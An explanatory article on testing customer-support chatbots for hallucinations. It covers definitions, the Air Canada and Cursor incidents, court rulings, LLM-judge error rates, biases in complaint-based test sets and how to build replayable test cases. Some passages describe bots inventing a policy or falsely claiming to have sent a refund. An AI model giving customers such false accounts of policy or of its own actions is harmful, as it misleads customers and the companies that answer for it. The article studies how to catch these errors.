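# Testing customer-support chatbots for hallucinations: test sets built from reported failures, and grading by language models

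## What counts as a hallucination in customer support

A support bot is an AI system that answers a company's customers, either in place of a human employee (an operator) or before one steps in. Older support bots picked their replies from prewritten text. Many newer ones run on a large language model, which composes each reply afresh and can therefore produce a fluent but false sentence, usually called a hallucination. In customer support, the word also tends to cover statements that the evidence available to the bot does not support. That evidence includes any documents, customer records and results of its own lookups that the bot could consult when it answered.

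To measure how often a chatbot hallucinates, companies commonly collect wrong answers that customers and staff have reported, then rerun those conversations on each new version of the bot. A second language model, called the judge, grades the new answers and flags any it classifies as containing a hallucination. The number of flags depends heavily on what the company instructed the judge to look for, which varies a good deal between companies.

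### From the customer's message to the reply

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working support bot in unusual detail. The bot answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. Its language model receives the conversation so far, the date, and a fixed set of instructions, which include the service rules and a map of the knowledge base (twelve files containing the company's written rules and help articles).

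The model can also call seven tools, which are small programs that fetch information. Five of them look up customer data, such as the status of an application or the terms of an offer. The other two search the knowledge base and open its articles. A simple search matches the model's query against the text and returns a handful of snippets. After each result, the model either calls another tool or finishes by answering, asking the customer a question, handing over to an operator, or sending the conversation back to general routing. To answer, it writes a draft, checks it against the evidence and the rules, and sends a revised version.

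Suppose an online shop runs a bot like this, and on 9 March a customer asks when the €60 for a returned kettle will arrive. The model searches the knowledge base for "refund" and finds an article with the general rule that the shop pays refunds to the original card within 14 days of the warehouse receiving the item, and keeps the €6 delivery fee. The model then looks up the order record, which shows that the kettle reached the warehouse on 5 March and that a refund of €54 is pending. The record also has a note that the payments team is running a fraud check on the account, which the bot's instructions forbid it to mention.

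A good reply combines the article and the order record to tell the customer that the shop received the kettle on 5 March and will pay €54 to their card by 19 March, and that the delivery fee is not refundable. A reader can trace each part of the reply to one of those two sources.

A bot can make mistakes before it writes anything. *CARE* (2026) examines a real conversation in which a customer complained about being charged for an unconfirmed order, then told the bot it was showing the wrong order. The bot's text acknowledged the correction, but the confirmation card underneath still showed the old order. The customer confirmed the card, and the conversation ended in a transfer to an operator before anyone had checked the right order. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists other faulty steps, such as issuing a refund without first confirming that the customer is eligible. The bot's final message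 can still read well after such a mistake.

### Five ways for the kettle reply to fail

Suppose the bot adds that the customer can collect the money in cash at any branch. Neither the article nor the order record mentions branches, so the statement is unsupported, even if it happens to be true.

If the bot promises €60, it contradicts the record, which gives €54. If it promises the money within 14 days of the customer posting the parcel, it distorts the article, because it gives the right number of days but counts them from the wrong event. Distortions are easy to overlook because most of the sentence matches its source.

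If the shop had moved to a 30-day limit in February and nobody had edited the help article, the same reply would give the wrong date, 19 March, even though the bot read its evidence correctly. Checking the reply against the evidence cannot catch this error, because the evidence itself is wrong. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own tests, which show whether the available sources support an answer but cannot guarantee that the sources are right.

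The bot could also tell the customer about the fraud check, which would be true and supported by the record but would break a response rule. The referral bot faces this problem in practice. When the customer asking is the friend who received an invitation, one of the bot's tools may return the bonus due to the sender. Quoting that amount would be accurate, but the rules forbid it. A bot can also break a response rule by leaving out something the rules require, such as a deadline.

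Finally, the bot could write "I've just sent your refund." The referral bot's seven tools only retrieve information, so a bot with that design cannot send a refund. This failure is worth separating from other unsupported statements because the customer will then stop chasing the money. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives its judge a separate flag for unsupported claims to have booked, sent, updated or cancelled something.

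### Which failures different organisations count

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." By that definition, the €60 promise, the outdated date and the refund that the bot never sent are all hallucinations. The line about collecting cash counts only if the branches do not hand out cash. Mentioning the fraud check does not count, and neither does declining to answer, which OpenAI puts in a separate category from errors.

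Stoianov and colleagues use a different test. Their judge flags an answer if it makes an assertion unsupported by the evidence, distorts or contradicts the evidence, or breaks a response rule. The cash line is now a hallucination even if it is true, and so is the mention of the fraud check, but the outdated date passes.

The trade article *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) defines the term differently again, limiting "hallucination" to false outputs such as a made-up citation or a wrong number. It uses "confabulation" for cases where a bot doesn't have the answer and instead gives something that resembles a real policy. Many of the cases that worry support departments would count as confabulations under this definition.

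These choices have a large effect on the results. On a benchmark of 500 logged conversations, the judge used by Stoianov and colleagues flagged 8.6% of the final bot's text answers. A single answer can receive several flags, and they break down like this:

- 0.8% of answers used knowledge from outside the evidence
- 8.0% distorted the evidence
- 0.2% contradicted it
- 6.3% broke a response rule

The 8.6% rate is therefore about ten times the share of answers that contain invented facts. Dropping rule breaches from the definition would barely change this bot's rate, which could not fall below 8.0% because that many answers distort the evidence. The same change could matter more for another version of the bot, which was trained to imitate a stronger model. Its rate was 13.6% and could fall as low as 10.2% without rule breaches.

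Human reviewers at the same company found a much lower rate when they counted only factual claims that the evidence did not support, which appeared in 0.6% of the final bot's answers. The definition does not explain all of the gap, because the reviewers read live conversations, while the benchmark consisted of requests that an earlier bot had failed to handle and passed to operators. But 0.6% is close to the 0.8% that the judge flagged for outside knowledge, the category nearest to what the reviewers counted.

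The 8.6% hallucination rate covers only the bot's answers, not the questions it asks customers. If the shop's bot asked "Which of your two kettles did you return?" and the customer had bought only one, the false assumption would not affect the rate.

### Air Canada and Cursor

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply and bought two tickets, and the airline then refused the discount. The case went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

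In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission." The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

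Nobody established that the Air Canada chatbot hallucinated, though commentators often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may have displayed text that an employee wrote. Even if a language model wrote the reply, it could have contradicted the current policy or correctly followed an old one. Telling these possibilities apart would require a record of the evidence the bot had at the time.

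The Cursor case is clearer. Cursor is a coding assistant made by Anysphere, and in April 2025 some of its users found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an email signed "Sam" explained the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature," according to eWeek. There was no such policy, and Sam was a support bot. The user posted the story on Hacker News and Reddit, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. A cofounder, Michael Truell, apologised for the incorrect response and said the company was looking into a bug that logged users out. In the terms of the kettle example, the bot's statement had no support, and it gave the customer a false explanation for what was probably a software fault.

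### Who answers for the statement

In 2026, a German court took a similar line to the Canadian tribunal. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify, whose website chatbot had wrongly described its two managing directors as medical specialists. The company argued that its contractor had trained the bot only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that those contained no such error. On 12 May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the bot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct. It rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes, and found that the company should have anticipated such an obvious question and made sure before launch that the bot answered it correctly. The court gave permission to appeal the ruling.

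Later that month a Munich court, LG München I (2026), granted an injunction against Google over false statements in its AI search summaries, and attributed the statements to Google itself. The case is less comparable to customer support because it concerned a search engine. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), no US court appeared to have decided a comparable case by June, though a California law now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

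In the Hamm ruling, the court asked whether the statement misled customers. It did not matter that the source documents were correct, and presumably it would not help a company to show that its bot had accurately repeated an outdated page. A test that only compares the bot's answers with its source documents would miss the outdated information.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A false alarm is an acceptable answer that the judge flags, and a miss is a wrong answer that it doesn't flag. Stoianov and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers. Their published figures imply the following counts, where an answer is wrong if at least one reviewer marked an error in it.

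| | Reviewers: wrong | Reviewers: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 523 | 107 (false alarms) |
| Judge did not flag it | 184 (misses) | 211 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong: 523 out of 630, or 0.83.
- Recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags: 523 out of 707, or 0.74.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge leaves alone: 211 out of 318, or 0.66.

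All three treat the human verdicts as the truth, although the researchers later found that some of those verdicts were mistaken.

Precision depends on how common wrong answers are, and 69% of the answers in this sample were wrong. If the judge had the same recall and specificity on 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, it would catch 37 of the 50 and raise about 320 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 0.83 to roughly 0.10. A report that gives only precision and recall therefore omits the share of wrong answers, which readers need to interpret the precision.

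A judge's recall and specificity can also differ between samples. This judge flagged a third of the acceptable answers in the 1,025, but only 8.6% of all answers on the benchmark, so its specificity on the benchmark must have been at least 0.91. The acceptable answers in the 1,025 were presumably harder to tell from wrong ones.

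## Collecting reported failures, and what the reports miss

To test a support bot on real failures, a company has to find them first. Customers report a few by writing a complaint or clicking a thumbs-down button. Others surface when a customer gets back in touch or asks for an operator, and staff find more themselves. All of these channels pick up some kinds of wrong answer much more readily than others, so the resulting test set overrepresents those kinds.

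### Complaints and thumbs-down clicks

Written complaints are the most detailed reports. A customer of the online shop who writes "your bot promised me €60 and I got €54" has identified the false statement and supplied the correct figure. But customers can only complain about errors they discover. Jake Moffatt learned that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong when the airline refused him the discount. If a chatbot instead tells customers who qualify for a discount that they don't, most will probably pay full price and never find out.

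Many comments are also too vague to use. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied feedback on two AI assistants that their company runs for other businesses. One answers questions using a client's knowledge base, and the other reads support tickets and suggests next steps to support engineers. In a set of 5,000 pieces of feedback, 42.3% of those about the first assistant and 21.5% of those about the second had enough detail to write a reusable factual correction. The rest were vague ("not helpful"), matters of taste, or specific to one conversation. The assistants' users include product specialists and support engineers, so shoppers would presumably give usable corrections less often.

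Few users click a thumbs-down button, even though it takes less effort than writing a complaint. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 0.6% of turns, up or down, and about 2% of conversations received any rating. The rate in customer support may well differ, since customers often have money at stake. When a customer does click thumbs-down, the company can't tell from the click which statement was wrong, or whether the customer objected to the facts, the tone or the policy.

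The customer's next message is a richer source of feedback. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each follow-up message and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of clicks. Nearly all of these signals were negative. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 75% of a hand-labelled sample. At first the model often misread pasted error messages as negative sentiment, so the researchers added a step to remove them. Support chats would pose a similar problem, because a customer can be angry about a lost parcel but have no complaint about the bot's reply. The method also needs a follow-up message, and a third of the conversations had none.

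When a customer doesn't report a problem, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot's answer was correct. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. Customers who have believed a false answer do the same. Nam and colleagues point out that a plausible but subtly incorrect answer can satisfy a user, and that a correct one can frustrate them.

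### Repeat contacts, transfers and surveys

Someone who contacts support again the next day may have received a wrong answer the first time. Reviewing repeat contacts reveals errors that customers run into quickly, such as instructions that don't work, but many repeat contacts follow conversations where the bot made no mistake. When Stoianov and colleagues compared their referral bot with the scripted bot it was replacing, the 48-hour repeat contact rate was 28.9% for the new bot and 34.1% for the old one. Human reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new bot's conversations. Even if all of those conversations had led to a repeat contact, they would account for only about a third of the new bot's repeat contacts.

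A 48-hour window also misses errors that customers discover later. A customer who is told on 9 March that €60 will arrive by 19 March has no reason to write again for ten days.

Transfers to an operator have a similar mix of causes. The referral bot hands over a conversation when the request needs authority the bot lacks, when the customer asks for a person, or when a dispute remains unresolved, for example because the customer rejects the bot's explanation. Only the disputes suggest a wrong answer, and the bot may have been right in those too. The number of transfers also depends on the bot's design. In the same comparison, the share of conversations that reached an operator fell from 36.7% to 19.2%. A team that looked for failures only among transfers would have had about half as many conversations to examine, whether or not the bot's answers in the other conversations had become more accurate.

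Some companies also survey customers straight after the conversation. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank does this by asking customers how likely they are to recommend the service. They warn that a company can raise its overall score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers directly to operators. Immediate surveys can also miss errors that customers discover later. A customer who has just been told that €60 is on its way will probably give the bot a good score, because they won't notice the missing €6 until the refund arrives.

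### Corrections by operators

Where operators check a bot's drafts before customers see them, the company no longer depends on customers to notice errors. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, tested such a system at Airbnb (the "agent" in the title is a human operator). A language model drafted two replies to a customer's message, and the operator did four things:

- chose the better draft
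- recorded whether they used it, and why
- rated the relevance of the documents behind it
- flagged any information that the model should have had but didn't

Forty operators did this alongside their normal work, each handling about 11 cases a day, and covered more than 5,000 cases. A rejected draft with a written reason can become a failure report with little extra work. But operators also reject drafts over formatting, so not every rejection involves a false statement. Operators can miss errors too. An operator who thinks the shop's old 14-day refund limit still applies will approve a draft that repeats it.

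Missing information was especially easy to forget. In a comparison of about 2,000 cases, some operators filled in the four items during the conversation and others afterwards. Human reviewers and a language model then checked whether the entries fitted what the operator had told the customer. For missing information, agreement was 76.5% when operators recorded it during the conversation and 63.9% when they waited. The delay made little difference to the other three items. In a typical lapse, the operator told the customer a refund amount but didn't record that the model had lacked it.

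Each item took a median of one to two minutes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that operators could tire of the task over a longer period. They suggest making most of it optional. This would save time, but operators would then choose which cases to comment on, which would bring back a form of the original problem. They propose giving more weight to the kinds of case operators tend to skip.

### Quality reviews

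In a quality review, trained staff read finished conversations and look for mistakes. They can find errors, including omissions, that neither the customer nor the operator noticed. Assessors who reviewed 674 of the referral bot's answers for Stoianov and colleagues found that the bot sometimes confused the person sending an invitation with the friend receiving it, and sometimes left out when a bonus would be paid. Customers who didn't know the rules required a payment date would struggle to notice that it was missing.

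The drawback is the amount of reading. In a later review of 722 conversation segments, the assessors found critical errors in about five (0.7%), so they read more than 140 segments for each one. A company could reduce the reading by reviewing only conversations with poor survey scores, but the reviewers would then also miss the errors that customers overlook.

### Triage

A report shows that somebody was unhappy with an answer, but not whether the bot hallucinated. Hazoom and colleagues give an example from business software. A user asked why an analyst couldn't reset a teammate's password from the admin panel, and the assistant replied that anyone with access to the panel could. The user marked this wrong and explained that in version 8.2 only people with the "Workspace Owner" role can reset passwords.

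To sort this report, the company would have to look up what evidence the assistant had. Several explanations are possible:

| Finding | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An article gives the Workspace Owner rule | The assistant contradicted its evidence | Change the model or its instructions |
| No article covers the question | Missing document | Write one |
| An article gives the rule for an older version | Outdated document | Update it |
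| A lookup returned the wrong software version | Tool fault | Fix the tool |
| Anyone with panel access really can reset passwords | The answer was correct | None |

These diagnoses can overlap. If the assistant makes an unsupported claim in answer to a question that no article covers, the company needs to write an article, but the case also belongs in a hallucination test because the assistant could have said that it didn't know.

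Correct answers can attract many complaints. If the shop's bot follows its instructions not to mention the fraud check, the customer may reasonably feel that it dodged the question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined messages from dissatisfied users in two large collections of chatbot conversations. It treats refusals and badly written requests, as well as poor answers, as possible causes of the dissatisfaction, and describes such feedback as a noisy signal for training models.

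Language models can do some of the sorting. Hazoom and colleagues gave a model the conversation, the user's rating and comment, and the documents the assistant had cited. The model flagged comments that contained a usable correction and wrote each correction up as a short knowledge-base entry. On 200 pieces of feedback, its classifications agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time. But the labels recorded only whether a comment had enough information for a correction, not whether the correction was true, so by default an administrator or another knowledgeable person at the client has to approve each entry before the assistant can use it.

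This filter would be a poor way to choose test cases for hallucinations. It would probably discard the complaint about €60 and €54, because that complaint concerns one customer's refund and contains no fact that anyone else could reuse, but a hallucination test should include failures of this kind.

Stoianov and colleagues used a model to sort operators' statements that it could not fully verify from the referral bot's sources. Of about 2,190 such statements, roughly 1,130 involved customer data that the bot's tools didn't return or returned incompletely. Another 580 concerned general rules missing from the knowledge base, and 480 concerned service procedures, such as whether the bank could reconsider a decision. If complaints follow a similar pattern, a company that blames the language model for all of them will often try to fix the wrong part of the system.

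The model also grouped statements that pointed to the same gap, and an editor reviewed each knowledge-base group with five examples. Human review was necessary because about a third of the gaps the model reported in a test were false alarms. Grouping is just as useful for complaints, because one outdated article can produce hundreds of them, and a test set that included them all would mostly measure one error.

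### The errors nobody reports

Suppose the shop's bot gives 10,000 answers in a month and 300 of them are wrong. In 100 cases the answer contradicts something the customer can see, such as the price on their receipt, and customers report 40% of these. The other 200 are plausible errors about company policy, and customers report 2%. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Kind of error | Wrong answers | Share reported | Reports |
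|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts something visible | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Plausible policy error | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Total | 300 | 15% | 44 |

Policy errors make up two thirds of the wrong answers but only one in eleven reports. The file is still useful because it contains 40 examples of visible errors, enough to look for patterns and to check whether a repair works. Someone would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen answers to find 44 wrong ones.

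The shop cannot work out from the file how many answers were wrong, because many combinations of error counts and reporting rates would have produced the same reports. If customers had reported 80% of 50 visible errors and 1% of 400 policy errors, the file would again hold 40 visible errors and 4 policy errors, but the bot would have given 450 wrong answers.

A fall in reports also doesn't prove that the chatbot has improved. Suppose the next version halves the visible errors to 50 but makes 300 policy errors, up from 200. At the original reporting rates, the shop would receive 20 reports of visible errors and 6 of policy errors. Reports would fall by 41% even though wrong answers rose from 300 to 350.

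Rerunning the reported conversations can mislead in a similar way. If a new version corrects 90% of the visible errors and 25% of the policy errors, it will pass 37 of the 44 tests (84%) but correct only 140 of all 300 wrong answers (47%).

A random sample of all the bot's answers avoids this distortion if someone checks them carefully enough to catch the policy errors. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the shop could expect about 10 visible errors and 20 policy errors, in their true proportions. It would also know the total number of answers checked, though turning these counts into a reliable overall rate takes further steps. Thirty failures spread over many topics are too few to study any one weakness closely, so the shop would also want the complaint file.

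Tests built from known failures can produce much higher failure rates than tests based on ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the models behind ChatGPT, includes both kinds of test for harassment rather than hallucination. On a set built from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's outputs broke the policy. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break it, about 1/300 of the first rate. OpenAI called the second method experimental, but no plausible correction to it would close the gap.

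By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a more developed version of the representative test. OpenAI drew past conversations at random, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and counted violations automatically. The sample still had gaps because it covered only text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### OpenAI's tests on conversations that users flagged

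The best-documented public example of testing for hallucinations on reported failures also comes from OpenAI. The company collects ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and measures how often a new model makes factual errors on them. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant rather than a customer-support chatbot, but these conversations are selected much as they would be for a file of customer complaints.

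In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims in these conversations were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. Its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims per response. The company cautioned that the conversations were "not a representative slice of all production traffic."

OpenAI has repeated the test for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a faster model for everyday use. On flagged conversations, the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. On a separate set of high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law, it made 52.5% fewer.

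OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains the method more fully and sets the flagged conversations beside two other collections. One represents ordinary ChatGPT conversations that involve a lot of facts, and the other consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looked for errors in the answers. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the error rates fell as follows:

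| New model | Flagged by users | Ordinary, fact-heavy | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | about 60% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 30% | about 30% | over 60% |

The flagged conversations alone would have given a misleading impression of the smaller model Luna's progress on high-stakes questions. A support bot could likewise improve more on refunds than on warranties.

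In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported separately whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The distinction would be useful in customer support, where a bot might stop promising €60 for the kettle but start giving the wrong payment date. OpenAI also said that error rates on this set should be much higher than in normal use, and warned against treating them as production rates.

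A support department could copy OpenAI's method of collecting cases more easily than its method of grading them. A grader with web access can check a historical date or a drug dose, but it needs the order record to check that a particular customer's refund is €54, because no web page lists that amount.

### Failures from an older bot

A set of past failures tends to favour whichever bot did not produce them. Suppose an old bot and a new bot each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with the errors falling at random. If the company tests the new bot on the old bot's 100 failures, it will get about 90 right. That looks like a large improvement, although the two bots are equally accurate. The old bot would look just as superior if the company tested it on the new bot's failures.

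A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the old bot would, by chance, get some of its reported failures right on a second attempt. Running both bots afresh on the collected cases is therefore fairer than assuming that the old one fails them all. But the comparison will still favor the new bot if the two have different lasting weaknesses. If the old bot regularly misstates delivery fees and the new one regularly misstates deadlines, a set of the old bot's failures will be full of questions about delivery fees rather than deadlines.

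OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in another of its tests, which uses prompts designed to trick earlier models into giving harmful help. Those models scored worse than Astra, and OpenAI said this was expected because the prompts targeted them.

The August results on factual errors show little sign of the problem. The improvement was about the same on flagged conversations as on ordinary fact-heavy ones, and it should have been larger if the flagged conversations strongly favoured the new models. This may be because the flags came from users of several earlier models, so GPT-5.5 Instant, the model used for comparison, may not have produced most of the flagged errors. A support team doesn't have that protection if it collects all its failures from the bot it is about to replace.

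Repairs aimed at the reported cases can exaggerate progress further. Hazoom and colleagues added users' corrections to the knowledge base. They then had a language model reword each entry until the assistant could find it, testing with the original question and several paraphrases. Afterward, the assistant found the right entry for 97.0% of the original questions, but for 77.3% of similar questions that users had asked in the past. Rerunning only the reported conversations would have missed most of the remaining failures.

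Finally, a test set of only failures has no examples of what the old bot did well. The shop's new bot could pass all 44 tests and still give wrong delivery fees to customers whom the old bot answered correctly. A random sample of ordinary conversations would include some of those customers.

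## Turning a reported failure into a repeatable test

Once the shop has a complaint worth testing, it needs to ask every later version of the bot the same question under the same conditions. Typing the customer's message into the live bot again is unreliable. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains that a language model can respond differently to identical input, that the tools read records that have changed since the complaint, and that the number of steps varies from run to run. A test case therefore has to store more than the message.

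The customer who complained about €60 and €54, whom we will call Marta Lindner, told the bot on 9 March that she had returned a kettle. When the bot asked for her order number, she gave it and asked when her €60 would arrive. The bot opened the help article but not the order record, and promised her €60 within 14 days of the kettle reaching the warehouse. On 20 March she complained that she had received €54.

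### Cutting the log and saving the evidence

The shop cuts the log after Marta's question about the €60, the last thing she wrote before the false promise. A new version of the bot then writes the next message. The log must leave out her complaint because it would give away the answer.

Some logs can be cut in more than one place. If the bot had promised €60 twice, cutting the log before the first promise would test whether a new version makes the mistake, and cutting it before the second would test whether the new version corrects a mistake already in the conversation.

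The shop also has to save the order record as it stood on 9 March, when it showed a pending refund of €54. By 20 March the record showed a completed payment, so a bot reading the live record would tell Marta that she already had her money. The test also has to give the bot the 9 March date and the version of the help article that applied that day.

The test has to save more than what the old bot looked up. That bot never opened the order record, so a file of its lookups would contain the help article but nothing about €54, and a better bot that asked for the record would not find it. Stoianov and colleagues store a full export of the customer's records from the time of the chat. Their system answers a new version's tool calls from that export, so each version can choose its own lookups.

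Marta complained 11 days after the conversation, so the shop must have saved the export before anyone knew it would be needed. The shop would have to keep an export for every conversation for some weeks, or use a database that can rebuild old records. Recording individual steps takes little space (Chawla and Koul's software needed at most 1.44 kilobytes for each), but a full export takes more and holds more personal data.

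### Masking personal data

Stoianov and colleagues replaced names, contact details and customer identifiers with invented ones before sending anything to outside models. Chawla and Koul's software removes sensitive values before it stores a recording. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues redact sensitive financial fields, and the bank limits who can open the logs and for how long.

The invented details have to match everywhere. If the shop changes Marta Lindner's name to Clara Vogt in the chat but not in the order record, the bot may treat the order as someone else's and refuse to discuss it. Blanking out the amounts would ruin the test, because nobody could tell €60 from €54. The shop can shift the dates if it moves all of them, including the date it gives the bot, by the same number of days. Even then, rules about weekends may give the wrong result.

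Such damage is easy to overlook. Stoianov and colleagues found faults in their data, including some caused by name masking, only when they investigated disagreements between their judge and human reviewers.

### Duplicates, labels and the standard

Dozens of customers may complain about the same missing delivery fee. To find near-duplicates, a company can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with complaints posted on X and removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Cosine similarity reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

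Two test cases can have similar wording without being duplicates. Another customer might ask Marta's question almost word for word about a kettle that arrived broken, for which the shop does refund the delivery fee. The correct answer would be €60 for that customer and €54 for Marta. Before removing duplicates, the shop should compare the evidence and the error in each case as well as the text. It should also note how many complaints each remaining case represents.

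Labels record the topic, the bot's version, the source of the report and the type of failure (in Marta's case, the bot contradicted the order record). They should also describe the specific error, so the shop can later tell a repeat from a new mistake.

Finally, the shop stores the standard for judging a reply. A simple program can check whether the bot opened the order record, but it shouldn't fail every reply that contains "€60", because a good reply might explain that Marta paid €60 and will get €54 back. A person or a language-model judge needs to check whether the reply states the refund correctly. The shop also can't assume that an operator's reply to Marta is a good standard, because operators can see records that the bot can't.

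The finished test case looks like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Three messages, ending with the question about the €60 |
| Date | 9 March |
| Evidence | The full order record and the help article, both as of 9 March |
| Original error | Promised €60 when the record showed €54 |
| Labels | Refunds; contradicts the record; customer complaint; bot version; number of similar complaints |
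| Standard | Refund of €54, by 19 March; delivery fee not refundable; no mention of the fraud check |

### What to rerun and what to hold fixed

A replay runs the new version of the bot on the stored conversation and stored records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replays from live reruns, which use current systems and are useful for checking whether someone has since resolved the customer's problem.

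A replay test must rerun the repaired part of the system to show whether the repair worked. Chawla and Koul showed this with six recorded incidents, including one in which a tool mistook an order number for the amount of a refund. One kind of test returned the recorded output at every step, so the repaired tool never ran and the test failed both before and after the repair in all six incidents. Another kind reran the tool on the recorded request, and it failed every faulty tool and passed every repaired one. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and checks themselves and used a simple stand-in for the language model, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

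For Marta's case, the shop should rerun the model, its instructions and the code around it, and keep her records fixed. Choosing which version of the help article to use is harder. If an outdated article had caused the failure, using the old version would reproduce the error however good the bot was. Using the current version would show whether editing the article worked, but a change in the result could then come from either the article or the bot.

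Because the bot's answers vary, Stoianov and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. They also tracked how often the bot asked a question or handed the conversation over instead of answering, since a bot can hallucinate less by answering fewer questions.

### A benchmark of difficult conversations

Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech used the same kind of replay to test their referral bot, but they didn't select conversations from complaints. They took a random sample of 500 conversations that the old scripted bot had failed to handle and an operator had finished. They cut each one at the customer's last message and had the new bot write one reply in place of the operator's, which ended the conversation.

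Random sampling avoids the reporting bias of a complaint file, but this benchmark covers only difficult conversations. It leaves out every conversation that the old bot closed without an operator, including those where a customer accepted a plausible false answer. Many of the 500 conversations may contain no false statement by the old bot, because the bot could also fail by having no suitable scripted answer.

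The researchers used these 500 conversations to choose between versions of their model, which can make the winner look better than it is. They therefore drew a second sample of 500 from the same source, logged two weeks later, and left out any customer who appeared in the training data or the first sample. They compared the final model with the one trained to imitate a stronger model:

| | Final model | Comparison model |
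|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, first sample | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Answers flagged, later sample | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| Conversations answered, later sample | 85.4% | 57.4% |

The final model's rate was 63% of the comparison model's on both samples, so there is little sign that the selection process had exaggerated its lead. Both models' rates were lower on the later sample, perhaps by chance or because those conversations were slightly easier. Only about 30 of the final model's answers in the later sample were flagged.

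The final model and the comparison model each had about 32 flagged answers on the later sample, but the final model answered about 140 more conversations. These counts don't measure whether the additional answers were useful.

### How test sets go stale

Suppose the shop starts refunding delivery fees in June. Marta's stored record still shows €54, but the current help article implies €60. If the shop replays the old record with the new article, the two conflict and no reply can be right. Keeping the old article would still test whether the bot reads its evidence correctly, but the test would no longer represent anything a customer could ask about. The shop eventually has to rebuild the case or retire it.

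New tools cause a similar problem because old exports may lack the data they need. When a record is missing, the referral bot's replay system returns an empty result and logs the gap, so staff can check whether the gap caused a bad answer.

A narrow fix can also make a test case less informative. If an employee added "kettle refunds exclude the €6 delivery fee" to the bot's instructions, the bot would pass Marta's test but would still wrongly promise to refund the €9 delivery fee to a customer returning a toaster.

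When the best of many versions is chosen by test score, that score is usually better than the bot's true performance, even if nobody adjusts the bot to the test. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions that all give wrong answers 10% of the time, and tests each on 500 questions. By chance, the best will typically have an error rate of about 7.5% on the test, but on new questions it would return to 10%. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same questions. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated use of the first 500 conversations may have had this effect.

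The shop can deal with these problems by keeping several sets of tests. A fixed regression set holds the failures the shop has already repaired. The current bot should pass nearly all of it, though a high pass rate shows only that old errors have not returned. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends testing after any change to the instructions, knowledge base, tools or model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that without such tests, a team can get stuck in a loop where repairing one failure creates others.

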